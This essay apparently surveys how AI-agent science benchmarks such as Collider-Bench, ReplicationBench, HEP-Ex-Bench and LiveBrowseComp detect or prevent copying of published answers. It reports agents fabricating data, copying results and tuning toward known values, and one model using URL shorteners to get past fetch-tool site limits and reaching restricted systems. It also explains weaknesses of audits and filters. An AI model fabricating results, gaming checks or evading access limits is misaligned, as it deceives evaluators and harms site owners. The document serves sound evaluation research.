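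Faroughy and colleagues write that some reference values come from curated recasts and others from public validation records. If a reference came from a recast, a copied CMS number would not match it exactly. This mismatch would rarely protect the task, because a recast good enough to serve as a reference should be well within 33% of the published value.

The benchmark's public release could be another source of answers. Faroughy and colleagues have put the code, the container and the tasks on GitHub and Hugging Face. They describe the reference values as hidden, but they say only that the values are missing from the agent's workspace, not whether the release also omits them. If the release includes them, an agent that finds the repository can read all ten answers in one place. If it doesn't, anyone who wants to score a new agent has to rebuild the answer key from the CMS papers, and a dishonest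 agent can do that too.

Collider-Bench therefore relies on the agent to obey the instruction, and on the audit to catch it if it doesn't.

### What the audit can catch

The auditor, or judge, is Claude Opus 4.6. It reads the completed template, the agent's report and scripts, and an extract from the transcript. It also has the hidden reference values, which help it to recognize a copy. An honest recast with approximate software would hardly ever agree with the reference to the last digit in every bin. The judge then assigns one of three labels:

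- *Passed* means that the submitted values come from a genuine simulation and analysis, even if they are far off.
- *Failed* means that the agent submitted no usable values, for example because it ran out of time.
- *Fabricated* means that the agent submitted values that do not trace back to a complete analysis, whether it invented them or copied them.

Of 364 runs, the judge passed 87%, failed 6% and labelled 6% as fabricated. The main test has only 180 runs, so the total probably includes simpler tasks in which the agents had to predict only the shape of each histogram. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced most of the roughly 22 fabricated submissions, and DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4-mini produced some of the others. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had nearly perfect records.

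These results are encouraging about the strongest agents, but the 6% includes more than copying. Faroughy and colleagues describe three typical patterns. In two of them, agents invented data, either by writing arrays of made-up numbers into the code or by replacing the physics simulation with a simple random generator. In the third, agents copied after their own simulations had selected no events. The paper does not report how many runs fall into each pattern.

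An approximation can be hard to tell from a fabrication. In a separate test, Faroughy and colleagues disabled the detector simulation, and GPT-5.5 wrote its own simplified version without being asked. On several tasks, the model scored about as well as before. A judge has to accept this kind of substitute but reject a random generator that produces a plausible histogram, although both are short programs that replace a missing part of the simulation.

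The audit has other limits:

- The judge doesn't see the whole run. Its extract from the transcript is 50,000 characters long, or roughly 20 pages, and a brief look at a HEPData table could easily fall outside it.
- The labels concern where the submitted numbers came from, and not what influenced them. Suppose an agent sees the published counts, notices that its own are too high, and tries other cross sections until they agree. Its final numbers come from a real simulation, so they fit the definition of a pass.
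- Faroughy and colleagues do not report a comparison between the judge's labels and those of human readers. Shao and colleagues did make such a comparison for their own audit, which missed about a quarter of the copied solutions.

The second limit seems the most serious, because a longer extract or a better judge would only partly remove it. If the agent gives a physical reason for each change, even someone who reads the full transcript may be unable to tell whether it would have made the same change without seeing the answer. Such tuning was probably uncommon in the published test, since agents that tuned their results to the CMS values would not have missed them by so much. A more capable agent's scores would be less reassuring, because honest skill and careful tuning would both produce good scores.

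### Leaving fabricated runs out of the average

Faroughy and colleagues exclude fabricated runs from each agent's average error because the values do not correspond to any analysis the agent carried out. But they keep an empty template in the average, with a distance of 1, so that the headline numbers reflect what happened in each run and no failures are silently dropped. The same argument seems to apply to fabricated runs.

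The judge rejected a large share of the runs from one agent, Haiku 4.5. It has no result on two tasks, so the judge must have rejected all three runs on each. On two other tasks it has a result from only one run, so the judge must have rejected the other two runs on each. Its averages therefore leave out at least 10 of its 30 runs in the main test.

Excluding fabricated runs is defensible because the metric has no natural value for them. If the agent copied the answer, the distance is close to zero and would improve its average. Assigning a distance of 1, as for an empty template, could also help the agent, because honest attempts can score far worse. On the sample paper's gluino task, Haiku's one remaining run has a distance of 18, and counting the two fabricated runs as 1 each would reduce its average to under 7.

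A pass rate doesn't have this problem, because each fabricated run can count as a failure. Suppose an agent makes 30 attempts, fabricates 10 and passes 6. Its pass rate is 20% if the fabricated runs count and 30% if they don't. The second figure usefully describes how well the agent does when it works honestly, but a scientist who delegates an analysis gets the dishonest runs as well. Excluding them also rewards an agent that fabricates mainly on hard tasks, since its remaining runs are mostly on easy ones. It would be better to report the 20% as the main result and the share of fabricated runs next to it.

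If an agent computed its counts but never wrote them into the template, the judge can also recover them from the files for the benchmark to score. This is fair to an agent that made a clerical mistake, but the numerical score can then depend partly on a language model's judgment.

### Other benchmarks with open sources

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers. The agents can read the paper and search the web, but they may not use the original authors' code or see the detailed scoring rubrics. PaperBench also reruns the submitted code, as Novák and colleagues note, so copying a number helps an agent less than it does in Collider-Bench, whose grader reads only the completed template. A copied result earns few points if the rubric also gives credit for the steps that lead to it.

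*PRBench* (2026) applies the idea to physics, with 30 tasks from 11 subfields. Each task starts from a published paper whose method the agent has to understand and carry out. Novák and colleagues group it with PaperBench and Collider-Bench as benchmarks that check agents against published results. They consider published results the weakest kind of reference because an agent may simply recall the value.

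*HEPTABENCH*, a framework from October 2026 by Menzo, Roman and colleagues, relies less on published values. In one set of tasks, agents calculate how well a detector far from the collision point could find a hypothetical long-lived particle. Menzo and colleagues compare the results with their own reference calculation and give credit for separate stages. Physicists have published similar studies of the same particle, but the reference calculation leaves out some ways of producing it, so a curve copied from those studies might not match. In a second set of tasks, agents derive formulas for particle decays in invented theories.

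Novák and colleagues describe the reference values in HEPTABench as hidden from the agent. In their comparison table, however, they count a value as hidden only if it is also absent from the web, and HEPTABench does not meet that standard. They don't explain why, but it is possibly because Menzo and colleagues print the long-lived-particle calculation and the rubrics in the appendices of their paper.

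HEPTABench separates the *task*, which includes the goal, the correct answer and the rubric, from the *scaffolding*, which is everything the agent receives at the start, such as instructions, formulas and data. A designer can change one and leave the other fixed. Menzo and colleagues used this separation to test the effect of specialist physics tools. On the decay tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 8% of trials without the tools and 79% with them, while GPT-5.5 succeeded every time without them. An evaluator could test the effect of source papers in the same way, by running a task once with the full paper and once with a version that lacks the results, to measure how much of the score depends on having the answer in view.

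## Removing the answer from the agent's reach

An audit can't rule out that a published value influenced an agent's work, so some designers prefer to keep the value from the agent. An agent that never sees the number can't copy it or adjust its analysis towards it.

A ban is hard for an agent to follow because it has to keep to the rule through hours of work, even when its own analysis has failed and the correct value is a few pages back in the same paper. Physicists use blind analysis because they don't trust themselves to ignore an available answer either.

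The hard part is finding every copy of the answer. Designers can edit the source paper, filter the web, replace the web with a stored collection of documents, or disconnect the agent from the web entirely, but each method leaves some copy of the answer within the agent's reach.

### Masking the source paper

Ye and colleagues released ReplicationBench in October 2025. It uses masking, which means removing the target values from a paper before the agent reads it. They invited astrophysicists to submit papers, approached other authors directly, and chose 20 papers that each had an author willing to work closely with them. These authors wrote most of the 111 tasks. Each paper's main results had to take less than six hours to compute on a four-core workstation with one graphics processor. If a small part of the work, such as a large simulation, needed more computation than that, the authors supplied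 the intermediate data.

The tasks range from counting the stars in a catalogue to writing a program that calculates gravitational forces. Their average difficulty is 4.1 on a scale from 1, for work that would take an outside expert a few minutes, to 9, for several weeks. Some tasks require several related numbers, such as an estimate and its uncertainty, and the agent gets credit only if all are correct, which makes a lucky guess less likely.

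A language model masks the paper. It receives the text in paragraph-sized pieces, together with the abstract, the task descriptions and the correct answers, and copies each piece word for word but replaces the target numbers with placeholders. Ye and colleagues also remove the figures, then prompt a language model to search the masked paper for any values that could still help with the tasks. The whole process costs less than $5 per paper.

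The final search matters because papers repeat their main results in the abstract, the tables, the captions and the conclusion. Suppose a paper states a result five times and the masking model catches each mention with a probability of 99%. The chance that at least one mention survives is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%,$$

which would expose about 5 of 111 tasks. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since the same result can be hard to recognize wherever the paper puts it another way. If a paper describes a sample as "12% smaller than the earlier catalogue of 850", it has given away the number 748 without printing it.

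Masking also removes information that an honest scientist would use. Without the figures, an agent can't check whether its own plot has the right shape. Some tasks build on the results of earlier ones, and when those results are masked, an early mistake can spoil every task that depends on it.

The mask covers only the agent's copy of the paper. Ye and colleagues did not give the agents a web browser, but their prompt explains how to install Python packages and forbids downloading the paper's original code. Neither instruction would make much sense without internet access, so ReplicationBench probably still relies partly on agents obeying the ban. An extension, ReplicationBench-Plus, seems more vulnerable because its 58 tasks come from 11 papers with complete published workflows that regenerate their results automatically. An agent could download a workflow and run it.

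### What happened without the mask

Ye and colleagues also ran the benchmark with unmasked papers. In the prompt, they still told agents never to substitute values quoted in the paper for their own results, and to return nothing if they could not compute a result. The table compares the scores, and its last column comes from a separate test of recall.

| Model | Score with masked papers | Score with unmasked papers | Change in points | Correct guesses without running code |
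|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 46% | +27 | 7.6–8.1% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 23% | +9 | 7.1–8.0% |
| o3 | 16% | 24% | +8 | 8.0–8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 22% | +7 | 5.9–6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 16% | −2 | 1.8–2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 16% | −3 | 4.1–5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 19% | −3 | 5.0–5.1% |

Without the mask, Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than doubled its score. Ye and colleagues attribute the gains to direct copying, often after several failed attempts at the task. They write that certain agents scored "15-20%+ higher" without the mask, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained that many percentage points. The other three models gained 7 to 9 points, which is roughly half of their masked scores or more.

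The smaller gains are less certain because each unmasked score comes from a single run and the masked averages have standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. The small drops for the other three models are probably noise.

Those three models were also the newest in the test, so a ban alone may have been enough for them. The case for masking would be weaker if newer models reliably followed bans, but a designer can't know in advance whether the next model will. Masking is therefore worth using, since $5 per paper is a small price for guarding against a 27-point error.

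In early runs, the experts who read the transcripts occasionally found agents fabricating answers, for example by writing a "best-guess fallback" into the code. Masking can't prevent this. Ye and colleagues report no sign of guessing or cheating in their final runs, but they had both masked the papers and improved the prompt, so masking may not be the only reason.

### Testing for recall

To find out how many answers the models already knew, Ye and colleagues took away the tools for running code and made each model submit its best guess for every task. Every model was right less than 9% of the time. They conclude that leakage is not a concern in their setup, but caution that the rate is not a strict upper bound.

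o3 guessed about 8% of the answers and scored only 16% with all its tools, so recall could account for up to half of its score. The real share is probably lower, because the answers that are easiest to guess may well belong to easy tasks that o3 could also solve honestly, and because a model can make a good guess from general knowledge of astrophysics without remembering the paper. Recall looks like a minor problem for GPT-5, which guessed about 2% and scored 18%.

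### Blocking sites

An evaluator can filter an agent's requests to keep it from finding the original paper online. A blocklist blocks the sites on it and permits all others, while an allowlist permits only the sites on it. Han and colleagues used a blocklist to cut their search agents off from Hugging Face.

If the evaluator's filter only removes blocked sites from search results, an agent can still open a page whose address it knows. If the filter is in the tool that fetches pages, an agent with a shell may be able to download the page with another program. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, a guide from the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models, describes filters at the network level, which apply to every program on the machine.

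Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which its model Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. A shortener gives a page a second address, so a filter that checks only the requested address against a blocklist won't find a match. A network filter is stronger because it should still block the connection to the site itself.

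A blocklist is unlikely to cover every copy of a scientific result. The same paper may be on the journal's website, a preprint server, a university repository, the author's home page and a web archive. Later papers quote its main numbers, and search results may show the relevant sentence before the agent opens any page. To hide the Higgs mass, a blocklist would have to include a large share of physics websites.

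An allowlist is safer because it blocks unknown sites by default, but the permitted sites may also contain answers. In CAISI's evaluations, agents used the internet mostly to install software packages. CAISI now permits this in its cybersecurity tests, along with access to certain approved sites. In the Higgs task, even allowing package installation would leak the answer, because "particle", a Python package physicists use to look up the properties of particles, includes a table of their masses. GitHub poses a similar problem because it hosts both the software an agent needs and the code behind many published results.

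### Limiting search by date

A date limit restricts the agent to pages from before the result came out. If a paper appeared in 2024, the evaluator might permit only pages from 2023 or earlier. The evaluator doesn't need a list of sites to block, and the limit in principle excludes every mirror and later citation.

The search engine has to estimate how old each page is, usually from a date in the page's metadata or text, or from when it first found the page. Any of these can mislead. Somebody may have started an encyclopedia article on the Higgs boson in 2005 and added the mass years later, and a filter that uses the creation date will let the current version through. An old news story may have links to recent headlines beside it. Searching archived snapshots is more reliable, because a copy saved in 2011 can't contain a sentence from 2012, but archives are incomplete.

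Choosing the cutoff date can also be difficult. CMS and ATLAS announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012, but both had already reported hints near 125 GeV the previous December. A cutoff early enough to exclude the hints would also exclude the instructions for using the public data, which CMS released years later. The simplified analysis by Jomhari and colleagues dates from 2017. Other reproduction tasks will often have the same problem, since scientists tend to release their data and document their software with the result or after it.

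### Replacing the web with a fixed collection

An evaluator can let the agent search and open only a stored set of documents, instead of filtering the web. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues built such a set for BrowseComp, whose 1,266 questions originally came with answers but no supporting pages.

They first gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it search the web for pages that supported each clue in the question. o3 produced no usable evidence for 124 questions, and the team dropped another 137 because it could not download all the pages o3 had cited. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005. They marked the passage that supported each clue, and if evidence was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. 830 questions passed.

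A collection of only relevant pages would make the search too easy, so Chen and colleagues added distractors. They used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent these to Google, and saved the results. The collection has 100,195 documents. On average, about six provide evidence for a given question, and about three contain the final answer.

The students did not identify answer documents by searching for the answer's exact words. If a question asks how many papers somebody has published, that person's web page may list seven papers without giving the number 7. This also makes masking difficult, because deleting every "7" from the page would not hide the answer.

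BrowseComp-Plus keeps the answers in its collection because the task is to find them. A fixed collection can still leave out material that gives the answers away too directly, such as reposted answer keys and other agents' logs. BrowseComp-Plus took its distractors from ordinary Google results, which could include such material, so a designer who copies this method should screen them. One thorough check is enough because the collection doesn't change.

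The main benefit is reproducibility. The web changes daily, and search companies don't disclose how they rank pages, so two agents tested a month apart may face different tests. With a fixed collection and search program, a difference in scores reflects the agents, apart from the usual variation between runs. An evaluator can also keep the agent the same and change the search program. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, a standard method that matches keywords, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches texts by meaning. Switching from BM25 to the Qwen model raised GPT-5's accuracy from 56% to 70% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 14% to 37%. On the live web, an evaluator couldn't separate the effect of the search program from the agent's ability.

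In another of their tests, GPT-4.1 answered 15% of the questions with keyword search and 93% when the team gave it all the evidence documents, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in searching. Testing search and testing reasoning about evidence therefore require quite different setups, and an evaluator can do either with a fixed collection.

The fixed collection has some drawbacks compared with live search. It is text only, so it doesn't test whether an agent can use interactive pages, images or unconverted PDF files. In the main experiments, the search tool returned five results at a time and only about the first page of each. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35% to 44%. The questions may also favour some agents, because the selection process began with pages that o3 could find. GPT-5 scored 60% with live Google search, between its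 two results on the fixed collection, so the collection is not clearly easier or harder than the web.

These losses would be more serious for a scientific benchmark, because much of the literature is in PDF files and many of the numbers are in interactive databases such as HEPData. The designer would also have to remove the answer from every document that states it. That seems feasible for an obscure measurement that a handful of later papers cite, but it is close to hopeless for the Higgs mass, because thousands of papers use the value as an input.

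A fixed collection doesn't affect what the model has memorized. With no search tool, GPT-5 answered 26% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions and o3 answered 20%, while most other models answered less than 5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the two models on BrowseComp. The result also casts some doubt on the recall test in ReplicationBench, where GPT-5 had the lowest recall rate. Perhaps it had learned few of the astrophysics results, but it may also have been less likely to guess.

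### Cutting the network

An agent with no network connection can't retrieve anything from the web, even through mirrors or shortened addresses. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. The evaluator has to install the necessary software and data beforehand and remove any answers stored on the machine, for example by deleting a program's version history if it includes the official fix.

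Cutting off an agent's internet access can make its score depend more on memory, because without documentation it has to remember how each program works. CAISI found that agents in its cybersecurity tests also used the internet to read documentation and to look up the factors of large numbers, as a human expert would. CAISI accepts that some tasks need full internet access, and that for others it may be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities.

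Whether agents have internet access also affects comparisons between evaluators. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, with internet access while others ran it without, and noticed the difference only by reading other evaluators' transcripts. The benchmark's documentation didn't make clear which setting to use. CAISI recommends that benchmark developers specify the network setting along with the task.

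Taking an agent offline doesn't stop the model from recalling an answer it learned in training. The only sure remedy is to use an answer the model could not have learned, such as one from freshly generated data.

### Why two laboratories withdrew live access

In October 2026, two leading AI companies took their models off the live internet for some internal work. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The suspension covers all of them and will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026).

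Later that month, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) explained that the models now work with a stored version of the web. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented sandboxed environments, which isolate a model from outside systems, as the way to contain models during research.

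Anthropic made its change mainly because of Claude's actions on real websites, not because of leaked answers. Claude had submitted a sensitive form, run commands on a server through a software flaw, and reached data that was behind a fee or an access token. The company considers the impact minimal, but some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. OpenAI's change followed a series of its own incidents and was also not mainly about leaked answers. The company described it as a safety and security measure.

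Cutting off an agent's internet access protects real websites from the agent and keeps it from looking up answers online. A stored copy of the web also protects real websites, but if it includes the Particle Data Group's table, the agent can still look up the Higgs mass.

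## Scoring against values that were never published

Masks and filters can't stop a model from recalling a published value, so some benchmark designers have stopped scoring against published values. They argue that a match with the literature isn't evidence that the agent measured anything, because a recalled value always matches and a sound analysis sometimes doesn't.

Suppose the evaluator draws a new Higgs mass at random between 100 and 200 GeV and accepts answers within 1 GeV. An agent that always reports 125 GeV will match in about 2% of draws. If a sound analysis matches 60% of the time, an agent that does the analysis is 30 times as likely to match as one that relies on memory.

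If the correct values were never published, the agent can read every paper on the subject without finding an answer to copy, so the evaluator doesn't have to forbid or detect copying. The agent also can't tune its analysis toward the right answer, because it doesn't know which direction that is. The audit in Collider-Bench could easily miss this kind of tuning.

### Blind analysis, injected signals and CASP

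Physicists can blind an analysis by hiding part of the data from themselves or by having a program add a secret constant $\delta$ to every result, so that they see $x + \delta$ instead of $x$. A physicist who expects 125 GeV can't nudge the result toward it, because nobody on the team knows where 125 GeV lies on the shifted scale. The team removes the constant once it has agreed to accept the result, whatever it is.

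Blinding prevents bias, but a blind analysis can still be wrong. Physicists therefore test the method by injecting an artificial signal of known size into the data and checking that the analysis recovers it. Novák and colleagues cite the injection system at LIGO, the US gravitational-wave observatory, which moves the detector's mirrors to imitate a passing wave. In 2010, a small group at LIGO and its European partner Virgo secretly injected a signal this way. Their colleagues found it, studied it for months and drafted a paper before they learned that it was artificial.

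Every two years since 1994, biologists have tested predicted protein structures against unpublished experimental ones in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and working out the shape in a laboratory can take years. The organizers ask laboratories for structures that they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not yet published. Competing teams receive only the amino acid sequences and submit their predicted shapes before the experimental ones come out. Independent assessors then compare the two. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the structures with near-experimental accuracy without being able to look them up.

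An unpublished structure may still resemble a published one, which makes it easier for the teams to predict. CASP's assessors therefore sort the proteins by how much the known structures help.

### How HEP-Ex-Bench works

HEP-Ex-Bench, which Novák and colleagues released in November 2026, combines blinding with injection. The agent starts with a *public world*, a simulated dataset in the format of real CMS data, and a second simulation that uses the detector's default settings. It also gets a task description and a contract that fixes the output format. It then has up to 7.5 hours to write a pipeline, a program that takes in a dataset and returns a measurement.

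The agent has web access throughout. The most detailed prompt for the Higgs mass task names the CMS papers to follow and tells the agent to take "methods from the literature, not numbers". Collider-Bench has a similar rule, but there an agent can gain by breaking it.

Once the agent delivers its pipeline, the evaluator freezes it and runs it offline on the sealed worlds, which the agent has never seen. To make a sealed world, Novák and colleagues start with simulated background collisions, choose a Higgs mass and production rate, and add a matching number of Higgs events from a large pool. Some worlds contain no Higgs boson, so a pipeline that always finds one will be wrong on those. The number of background events also varies at random, by more than the total number of Higgs events, so an agent can't infer the size of the signal from the size of the file.

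The worlds also differ in how the detector behaves. Each has one of 13 detector profiles. One is the default, and the others slightly rescale and blur the measured momenta, change the share of particles that the detector identifies, or do both. If a profile makes every momentum 1% too high, a Higgs boson of 115 GeV appears at about 116.2 GeV. The Z boson, whose true mass is 91.2 GeV, appears at 92.1 GeV in the same world, so a careful pipeline can measure the shift from the Z bosons and correct the Higgs mass. A program that applies a fixed correction that the agent worked out on the public world will get the other worlds wrong.

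For each task, physicists also wrote a reference pipeline based on a published CMS method. It runs on the same worlds under the same contract, without access to the true values.

| Task | What the pipeline measures | Sealed worlds | Model with the best session |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiggsLepMass | Mass and production rate of the Higgs boson | 40 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HiggsWidth | Width of the Higgs boson, which is inversely related to its lifetime, and its production rate | 30 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
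| LepCalib | Corrections for how the detector measures electrons and muons | 10 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| JetCalib | Corrections for how it measures jets, which are sprays of particles from quarks and gluons | 10 or 32 (the paper gives both) | Gemini 4 Argon |

### The score for one world

In world $i$, the pipeline reports a value $x_i$ with an uncertainty $\sigma_i$. The evaluator knows the true value $t_i$ and the uncertainty $\sigma_{\text{ref},i}$ that the expert pipeline reported for the same world. The *pull*,

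$$z_i = \frac{x_i - t_i}{\sigma_i},$$

is the distance between the result and the truth in units of the pipeline's own uncertainty. The penalty for the world is

$$\Delta_i = \ln\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_{\text{ref},i}} + \frac{1}{2}\left(z_i^2 - 1\right).$$

The formula comes from reading the report as a bell curve centred on $x_i$ with width $\sigma_i$, and asking how much probability density it puts on the truth. The negative logarithm of that density is

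$$\ln \sigma_i + \tfrac{1}{2} z_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi .$$

The penalty $\Delta_i$ is the value of this expression for the pipeline minus its value for an expert with uncertainty $\sigma_{\text{ref},i}$ and a pull of 1. A penalty of zero therefore means the pipeline did as well as an expert with a typical error.

In a world where the true mass is 115 GeV and the expert's uncertainty is 1 GeV, an agent that reports 125 GeV from memory, with an uncertainty of 1 GeV, has a pull of 10. The logarithm is zero, and the penalty is $(100 - 1)/2 = 49.5$. The table compares this with other reports.

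| Report, in GeV | Pull | Precision term | Pull term | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 ± 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 116 ± 0.25 | 4 | −1.4 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| 125 ± 10 | 1 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 125 ± 1 | 10 | 0 | 49.5 | 49.5 |

The expert's real uncertainty is probably smaller than 1 GeV, since CMS has measured the mass in this channel to 0.12 GeV with a larger dataset. An expert uncertainty of 0.2 GeV would add 1.6 to every penalty in the table.

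The second row shows why an agent can't gain by claiming more precision than it has. Suppose its typical error is $s$. If it reports an uncertainty of $\sigma$, its average penalty is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} - 1\right),$$

which is lowest at $\sigma = s$. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper: the best policy is to report one's honest uncertainty. If a pipeline crashes or returns nothing, the evaluator charges it as if it had reported the middle of the allowed range with a very wide uncertainty. For the Higgs mass that costs about 4.5, so an agent does far better to return nothing than to insist on 125 GeV in a world where it is wrong.

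In a world where the mass happens to be 125 GeV, the remembered value would earn a better score than the expert's, which is one reason for using many worlds. Novák and colleagues average the penalties over the worlds and add smaller ones for faults that a reviewer would look for, such as a statistical model that fits the data poorly or a report that disagrees with the agent's own fit. The score is

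$$S = e^{-2\Delta_{\text{total}}},$$

and they state it as a percentage of the expert's. If a pipeline is accurate but its uncertainty is twice the expert's, its penalty is $\ln 2$ and its score is a quarter of the expert's. The expert could reach the same precision with a quarter of the data, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of events.

### How the agents did

Novák and colleagues gave each of eleven models nine sessions per task, three with each of three prompts that offered increasing guidance. Averaged over the four tasks, Gemini 4 Argon reached 60% of the expert score, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. No open-weight model exceeded 10%. Six of the 99 sessions on JetCalib scored higher than the expert, all of them by Gemini 4 Argon, but no session matched the expert on the other three tasks.

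Three sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 with the same Higgs mass prompt scored from 8% to 89%. Among the five leading models, average scores were no higher with an expert's step-by-step plan than with only some physics background. Unreliable execution therefore seems to be a bigger problem than missing knowledge, though three sessions per prompt is a small sample.

The uncertainties agents reported were too small far more often than too large. Collider-Bench could not have revealed this fault because its template includes only event counts. The fault is serious in practice because a physicist who trusts an understated uncertainty may mistake a fluctuation for a discovery.

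Novák and colleagues also built flawed submissions to check that they would score poorly. On the Higgs mass task, a pipeline that understated its uncertainties reached 34% of the expert score, one that skipped the detector calibration reached 4%, and one that reported a memorized value reached less than 1%. The last result is good evidence that recall doesn't produce a high score. They also tested the isolation of the runs with ten hostile pipelines that tried, for example, to read the true values or open a network connection.

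In one test, however, a LepCalib submission with fabricated data about how often the detector identifies particles still scored 69%, higher than any model's overall average. LepCalib averages the scores of four groups of corrections, and the fabrication presumably lowered only one of them. A high score makes it unlikely that the agent faked the whole analysis, but part of it could still be false.

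### Simulations are not nature

The JetCalib sessions that beat the expert corrected the jets' energy scale about as accurately as the expert did, but scored higher because they reported uncertainties about half as large. The expert's uncertainties are larger mainly because they allow for differences between simulated and real physics, and the sealed worlds contain few such differences. On real collisions, the expert's caution might be justified and the agents might be overconfident. Scores above 100% are therefore weak evidence that an agent is better than a physicist.

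An evaluator can inject only effects that somebody has thought of simulating. Skilled experimenters also notice when data don't behave as the simulation predicts, but HEP-Ex-Bench tests this only for the changes in its detector profiles and, in some HiggsWidth worlds, a changed theory prediction. Novák and colleagues propose building future worlds with other simulation programs, which would add some realistic disagreement between data and simulation. Adding artificial signals to real data, as LIGO does, would go further, but the evaluator wouldn't know everything else in those data.

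The objection is weaker for low scores, because a pipeline that can't recover a known mass from a simplified world is unlikely to do better on data from a real detector.

An earlier competition used the same principle for a narrower task. *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (2024) describes an official contest of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2024, in which teams measured a Higgs signal in simulated collisions. According to Novák and colleagues, the organizers ran each submitted model on many pseudo-experiments, each with a newly drawn signal strength and new distortions of the data. They scored how wide the reported uncertainty ranges were and how often they contained the true signal strength. *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (2025) explains that the organizers wanted a common test because researchers had published many methods for handling such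 distortions but had tried them on different datasets. Teams began with precomputed quantities for each collision, so the contest covered only the final statistical step of an analysis.

### Invented laws of physics

A designer who doesn't need a realistic simulation can make up the laws as well as the values. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 small simulated worlds whose physics differs from ours. In some, gravity fades unusually fast with distance. Others contain invisible particles, or a force that periodically reverses direction. The agent places test particles, chooses their speeds and charges, and receives their paths with added noise. After a fixed number of rounds, it submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts how particles move.

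To pass, the program has to predict the paths of new particles within a set error, and a language model has to give the explanation a high mark on a rubric written by people. The explanation is graded because a flexible formula can fit the data without capturing the law. The model that made the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

Recall can hurt an agent here, since an agent that assumes Newton's law of gravity will usually be wrong. The strongest of the eleven models that Wiemann and colleagues tested in spring 2026 passed about half of the worlds. They consistently failed when they had to infer something hidden, such as an unseen type of particle.

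Each world has a single fixed law, so its answer stays new only until someone publishes it. Wiemann and colleagues have released 11 of the worlds with their grading rubrics and kept the other 11 private. A model trained on the released worlds could simply remember their laws. Novák and colleagues, by contrast, can reuse an old task by drawing new masses.

### Recent facts

For questions about the real world, a designer can use facts too recent for the model to have learned. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions in the style of BrowseComp, each with at least one clue that depends on a fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from databases of news events, films, video games, software flaws, sports matches and earthquakes. The benchmark leaves out widely reported events, which developers might add to a model soon after they happen.

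Without tools, every model tested answered fewer than 2% of the questions. On BrowseComp, by comparison, one model found the answer to 44.5% of the questions without tools in at least one of four attempts.

With search tools, all eleven models scored lower on LiveBrowseComp's new questions than on BrowseComp. The abstract reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the paper's table shows drops of 13.8 to 35.8, with a median of about 30. The models' ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp with 51.4% but sixth on LiveBrowseComp with 37.6%.

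*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the drop to the loss of memorized knowledge, and its main evidence is a comparison with people. Human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, in similar time, so the new questions don't seem harder. This is a good control, but it doesn't isolate memory as the cause. Pang and colleagues documented copies of BrowseComp answers online, which an agent can retrieve without remembering anything. Search engines may also index recent, obscure pages less well, which could affect agents and people differently.

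A benchmark built on recent facts also goes out of date quickly. This one appeared in May 2026, so its facts are now more than six months old, and developers may have trained newer models on them. The dataset is on Hugging Face, and the paper prints two questions with their answers. Keeping the old questions gives newer models an unfair advantage, but if the designers replace them, they can't compare new scores directly with earlier results.

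### Unpublished proofs

Mathematicians often have results they have proved but not yet published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*. They posted encrypted answers online, invited anyone to try the questions with an AI system, and made the answers readable on February 13. They allowed web searches because they believed the answers had never appeared on the internet.

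In at least two cases, important parts of the answer were already public. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, had contributed a question about a measure from quantum field theory. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reported that he had overlooked a partial proof on his own website, which the Wayback Machine had archived. In the team's tests, a version of ChatGPT quoted the partial proof and wrongly called it a detailed one. The question had a yes-or-no answer, so a grader that checked only the verdict would have accepted this response, but Hairer read the argument and did not accept it.

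The other case was a question about how to solve a large system of equations efficiently. An AI system's solution was correct and faster than that of Tamara Kolda, who had set the question. She then searched for the idea and found it in an existing paper, which the AI's solution had not cited. Her original solution didn't use the idea, so comparing the two would not have revealed the source.

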